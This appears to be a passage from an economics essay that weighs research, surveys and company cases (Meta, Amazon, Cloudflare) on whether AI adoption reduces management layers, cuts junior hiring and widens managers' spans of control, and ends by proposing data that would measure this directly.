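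Ewens and Giroud measure AI adoption as the share of a company's job advertisements that involve AI, using data from Tania Babina and colleagues. They compare each company with itself over time and adjust for the year and the company's total assets. The coefficient relating the number of layers to the AI share is −0.61. They don't state the units, but if the share runs from 0 to 1, a company whose share rises by ten percentage points has about 6% fewer layers, or about two-thirds of a layer for a company with 11 layers, which is typical of this part of the data.

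The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% fewer layers to slightly more layers, so the result is significant only at the 10% level. Three other measures of AI adoption give results of similar strength, but they come from the same job advertisements, so they add little independent support.

Only 18% of the companies gained or lost layers during the period, and three-quarters of the changes were gains. If changes were equally common in the AI analysis, its 5,505 yearly observations would include about 215 changes, of which about 54 would be losses. The estimate may therefore mean that companies adopting AI were less likely to add a layer, not that they removed one.

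In a revised version of their paper, which covers 3,454 companies and 18.1 million employees, Ewens and Giroud find an average of six hierarchical layers instead of the ten in the earlier version. They still report that hierarchies are flatter after firms adopt AI, but the revision shows how much the number of layers depends on the data and on how researchers group jobs.

The layers in the earlier version can't all be levels of supervision. The median company has about 710 employees, and the median number of layers is eight. If every layer supervised the one below, a company of that size with eight layers would have an average span of about 2.4, far below Gallup's median team of five or six. Many of the layers are probably career grades, such as engineer and senior engineer, and people in different grades can report to the same manager.

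The résumés end in 2023, so the study mostly covers AI from before ChatGPT. An earlier study by Babina and colleagues, also from that period, found that US firms that invested more in AI came to employ a larger share of junior staff, often highly educated and technical, and a smaller share of middle managers and senior staff. Ewens and Giroud consider this consistent with flatter hierarchies. But Babina and colleagues also found that firms investing in AI grew faster, and growing firms may hire many junior people for reasons unrelated to supervision.

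### Fewer layers without wider spans

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, 100 team leaders, ten area managers and one head, and everyone above the agents has ten direct reports. If it removes the layer of area managers, the head has 100 direct reports instead of ten. The average span rises only from 10 to 10.9, and each team leader still has ten agents.

A company's spans can also narrow when it loses its lowest layer. If each senior agent used to supervise two trainees and the company stops hiring trainees, the hierarchy gets shorter and the senior agents no longer supervise anyone.

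Layers can also disappear because a company shrinks. In Ewens and Giroud's data, companies with 10% fewer employees have about 3% fewer layers. Their main AI estimate adjusts for assets rather than the number of employees, so a company that cut staff after adopting AI could appear flatter even if its spans stayed the same.

### Fewer junior staff

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied generative AI more directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, collected by the data company Revelio Labs. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the employment in the data.

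Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. Six quarters later, it had fallen by about 9% at adopters relative to the others. Senior employment had long been growing faster at adopters, and this trend didn't change. The fall in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters lost fewer junior workers than before and promoted slightly more.

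The fall in junior employment was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment in these occupations fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed occupations at firms that adopted AI, after accounting for the same difference at other firms. Senior employment in the most exposed occupations kept growing.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a similar pattern in US payroll records, rather than LinkedIn profiles. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to trend after late 2022. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or rising. The payroll study compares occupations, so it does not show whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI.

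Researchers in Sweden compared occupations within the same employers and found a fall of about 5.5% for the same age group. There, too, employers mostly slowed their hiring. ProMarket, an economics website, reports that departures changed only about a quarter as much as hires. Swedish employers generally have to lay off their newest staff first, which limits their choice of whom to dismiss.

#### What a changing mix of staff means for spans

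The firms that adopted AI in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data have about 70 junior employees for every 100 senior ones. A relative fall of 9% would reduce that to about 64. If the junior employees were the workers and the senior ones the experts, the span would have narrowed by 9%.

But their senior group includes everyone at associate level or above, and many associates supervise nobody. Suppose a manager leads five associates and four junior employees. The team has four junior and six senior people, including the manager, and the manager's span is nine. If the junior employees leave and the company doesn't replace them, the span falls to five. If the company promotes them to associate instead, the team has no junior staff, but the span is still nine.

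### Did AI cause the fall in junior jobs?

Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few of these firms could have automated much work. From September 2021 to the end of 2022, only about 30 firms a month advertised their first generative AI job, or roughly 500 of the eventual 10,433. The main comparison counts all 10,433 as adopters throughout, so most of the early fall happened at firms that had not yet advertised such a job.

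Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer junior people because they expected to automate the work soon, and slowing recruitment would cost less than laying people off later. They can't test this directly, and they note that the fall in junior hiring could prove temporary if firms overestimated what AI would do. If their explanation is right, the mix of staff changed before AI had taken over many tasks or saved experts much time.

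The study also compares firms by when they adopted AI. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before a firm first advertised a generative AI job. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after two years. This is stronger evidence that adoption affects junior employment, although a firm may start using AI well before or after it advertises such a job.

Other events could have affected adopters at the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. Adopters are heavily concentrated in professional services and in information, which includes software. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the same fall when they compared junior and senior staff within the same firm and adjusted for trends in each industry. They also found no sign that junior jobs at adopters were more sensitive to interest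 rates. But a firm that hired too many junior people during the pandemic could still have cut back and turned to AI as part of the same plan.

The May 2026 version uses a new download of the résumés to catch people who had been slow to add a new job. Late updates would otherwise make recent junior hiring look weaker than it was.

Other studies of the wider labour market found small effects or none. Chandar, who also worked on the payroll study, found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in a US household survey. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared unemployment using five measures of exposure and found significant differences with only two, and those differences were fairly small. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' reports of AI use to employment records and found no effect on earnings or hours.

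NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, cites a study in which the firms using AI most heavily hired more young workers, with gains six to 12 months after adoption. NetChoice has an interest in that conclusion, but the studies could also conflict because they measure adoption differently. A firm that advertises for someone to build AI into its work may have different plans from one that buys its employees a chatbot.

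### What surveys show about team size

Gallup's figures on direct reports are a much closer measure of span. According to Harter's *Span of Control*, the average rose by 1.2 people between 2024 and 2025, largely because the share of teams with 25 people or more grew by two percentage points. Two-thirds of managers still lead fewer than ten people, and 37% lead fewer than five.

If this shift accounted for the whole rise in the average, the managers who moved into the top group would each have gained about 60 direct reports. An AI assistant that saves a manager some time on each worker is unlikely to cause an increase that large, but merging teams or removing supervisors could. A few unusually large survey answers could also explain it.

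According to Fortune, the number of direct reports per manager has nearly doubled since 2013. Gallup's own figure is an increase of nearly 50%, which implies an average of about eight in 2013, so most of the rise had happened by 2024.

Other surveys give less direct evidence. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites one by the consultancy Korn Ferry. *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one by Betterworks, which sells performance-management software. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports on one by the Conference Board, a business research group.

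| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US managers | Number of direct reports | Average up from 10.9 to 12.1; median steady at five to six |
| Korn Ferry | 15,000 professionals worldwide | Whether their company cut management layers in the past year | 41% said it had |
| Betterworks | 521 HR and business leaders in the US and UK | Whether managers lead larger teams than three years ago | 47% said they do |
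| Conference Board | 775 leaders in several countries | Changes they expect as firms adopt AI | 38% expect fewer middle managers and 36% fewer front-line managers |

Harter gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question for Gallup's team-size figures. Lagonsin doesn't report how many people in the Betterworks survey said teams had become smaller, so the 47% doesn't show how far the average moved. The Korn Ferry figure counts employees, not companies, and large companies have more employees who could answer the survey. The Conference Board's figures are forecasts.

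All of these results come from organisations that stand to gain when companies take an interest in how they manage people. Gallup sells tools for selecting and developing managers, and Harter recommends those tools at the end of the article. Betterworks recommends more support for managers, which its software is meant to provide. This is a reason to be careful with their advice, but not evidence that their figures are wrong.

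None of the published results compares team sizes at firms that use AI with those at firms that don't. In the Betterworks survey, 78% of leaders said their managers oversee people who use AI tools or agents. With AI this common, many teams that have grown will use it even if it didn't cause them to grow.

#### The manager's own work

Gallup's survey also suggests that AI could widen spans without reducing referrals or monitoring, by cutting the time managers spend on work of their own, such as serving customers or writing code. Almost all managers do some of this work, and it takes up a median of 40% of their time. Those who spend more than that tend to lead smaller teams.

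Suppose a manager spends 40% of the week on their own work and 10% on each direct report. The manager can then lead six people. If AI halved the time the manager's own work took, the manager could lead eight, even if each needed as much help as before. If the company instead gave the manager more of that work, so that it took 60% of the week, the manager could lead only four.

### Meta, Amazon and Cloudflare

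Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, describes several rounds of changes at Meta. In early 2023, during what Zuckerberg called the "year of efficiency", the company asked many managers to move to jobs without direct reports or leave. In May 2026, it cut about 8,000 employees, or 10% of its workforce, and dropped plans to fill 6,000 open positions. Managers were more likely than others to lose their jobs.

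Meta had also moved about 7,000 people, including some former managers, into a new Applied AI division in 2026. By September, it was asking some employees there whether they wanted to manage people again, according to Business Insider, which cited four people familiar with the matter. The offer was reportedly voluntary.

The 2023 cuts came too soon after ChatGPT's release for generative AI to have taken over much management work. They fit better with a general effort to save money after the pandemic hiring boom. AI played a larger part in 2026, partly because it was expensive. Meta argued that a flatter structure would speed up decisions and help offset the cost of its AI investments. A company can therefore cut managers to help pay for AI, even if AI does nothing to help the managers who remain.

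Meta resumed hiring managers from within, which suggests that some teams needed more management than they had. But Tronco's account covers one newly formed division, and new teams may need more coordination than established ones. The account gives no team sizes, so it doesn't show how much spans widened or narrowed.

In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked for at least 15% more individual contributors (people who don't manage anyone) per manager. A company with 1,000 individual contributors and 100 managers could meet such a target by moving 12 managers into non-management jobs. This would widen the average span whether or not the remaining managers had more time to supervise.

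Jassy presented the change as a way to work faster and with less bureaucracy. *AI and the Corporate Pyramid* considers whether AI or market conditions led to it and concludes that it is impossible to say precisely. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, includes Amazon among companies that are removing layers of middle managers as AI changes how they work. Neither account separates the effect of AI from Amazon's wish to cut costs.

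Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, gives AI a more central role. Goldman reports that the company cut roughly 20% of its workforce in spring 2026 while earning record revenue. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those who left were "measurers", his term for a group that includes middle managers, auditors, and finance and legal staff. He said the company had kept its engineers and had a record number of open positions.

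Record revenue makes financial trouble a less likely reason for the cuts. The cuts could raise or lower Cloudflare's spans, because removing middle managers raises the number of people per manager, while removing auditors and lawyers, many of whom supervise nobody, tends to lower it. Goldman calls such flattening "far from mainstream" and notes that the largest changes are still at technology-minded companies.

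### How the findings fit the theory

The next table sets the evidence beside the main mechanisms from the models.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Evidence from firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI does workers' routine tasks | Fewer workers; the span may narrow at first | Junior employment falls while senior employment holds |
| AI helps workers with hard problems | Firms hire workers who know less | Cognizant's hiring plans fit; Hosseini and Lichtinger find no sign of it in job advertisements |
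| AI answers questions in the expert's place | Workers per expert drop suddenly | No direct evidence |
| AI agents replace workers under experts | More people become experts, each with fewer human workers | Slightly more promotions at adopters |
| AI makes coordination or knowledge cheaper | Wider spans and possibly fewer layers | Fewer layers at adopters; larger average teams, with no link to AI use |

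Automation of workers' tasks has the best support. Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked at the tasks in job advertisements from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms, but not in advertisements for senior jobs. The decline for junior jobs is only marginally significant, but the difference between junior and senior jobs is somewhat clearer.

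They also tested whether tasks that used to belong to senior staff had moved into junior jobs, as one would expect if AI helped less knowledgeable workers do harder work. They found no such movement. Cognizant may be an exception, or a firm may look for less knowledge in applicants without changing the tasks it advertises.

The size of the fall is harder to explain. In Xu and colleagues' example with 15-minute referrals, worker-level automation narrows the span by at most 3.5% when one firm adopts AI, and by about 17% when all firms do and the supply of skilled workers stays fixed. The 9% fall in junior staff relative to senior staff lies between these figures, but that is little evidence for the model because so many senior staff are not experts. Xu and colleagues also assume that firms change their hiring because of what AI already does, not what they expect it to do.

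There is also little support for the model's prediction that worker-level automation should make firms look for workers who know more. Graduates of less selective universities should then lose the most, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found the largest relative falls among graduates of mid-ranked universities, and smaller ones at the top and bottom. A university's prestige is a crude measure of what someone knows, but the pattern doesn't suggest a simple move towards better-qualified recruits.

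The two studies based on job advertisements appear to conflict, since flatter firms should have relatively more junior staff, not fewer. But the studies cover different periods and different kinds of AI. The machine-learning systems of the 2010s often needed additional technical staff, whereas generative AI can write code and text that junior staff used to write. Both findings could also be true of the same firm if it stopped hiring beginners and so lost its lowest layer.

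### Data that would measure the span directly

Each of the main studies has part of the necessary information.

| Study | AI use | Reporting lines | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewens and Giroud | Share of job advertisements involving AI | Layers inferred from careers | None |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | First advertisement for a generative AI job | Seniority only | None |
| Gallup | None in the team-size figures | Number of direct reports | Share of time on managers' own work |
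| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (customer support) | When each agent got the assistant | None | Requests for a manager, without the time they took |
| He and colleagues (code review) | Label on each pull request | None | Number and duration of reviews |

Researchers could get closer with existing data. Revelio's seven levels of seniority distinguish managers from associates, although Hosseini and Lichtinger combine the two groups. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, by Gulati and colleagues, uses Revelio's profiles to count managers at listed companies. Doing the same for firms that adopted generative AI would show whether the number of non-managers per manager fell along with junior employment. It would not show who reports to whom, or how much time managers spend helping people.

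To measure how AI has changed the number of workers each expert supervises, researchers need records from inside firms. Personnel systems can show each person's manager month by month. Software logs can show when each worker started using AI and for which tasks. Ticket and review systems can show how often workers asked an expert for help, and how many minutes the expert spent answering questions and checking AI output. These last records need to separate working minutes from waiting time.

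These records would also have to cover AI agents. Smith (2026), in *Your next manager may have three employees and 19 agents. Who's accountable?*, reports that technology chiefs at CVS, Broadridge and IBM see parts of the manager's job passing to people who aren't managers. A personnel system would record a span of three for the manager in the title, or 22 if it counted agents, and a span of zero for an employee who oversees ten agents if it didn't.

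A firm could introduce AI to its teams in random order and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting, which would separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates or company-wide cuts. The study would have to run until the firm had replaced a good part of its staff, probably two years or more, because any narrowing of spans caused by less knowledgeable recruits would appear only as they arrived. To detect this, researchers would need to record how often new recruits and the people they replace ask for help.
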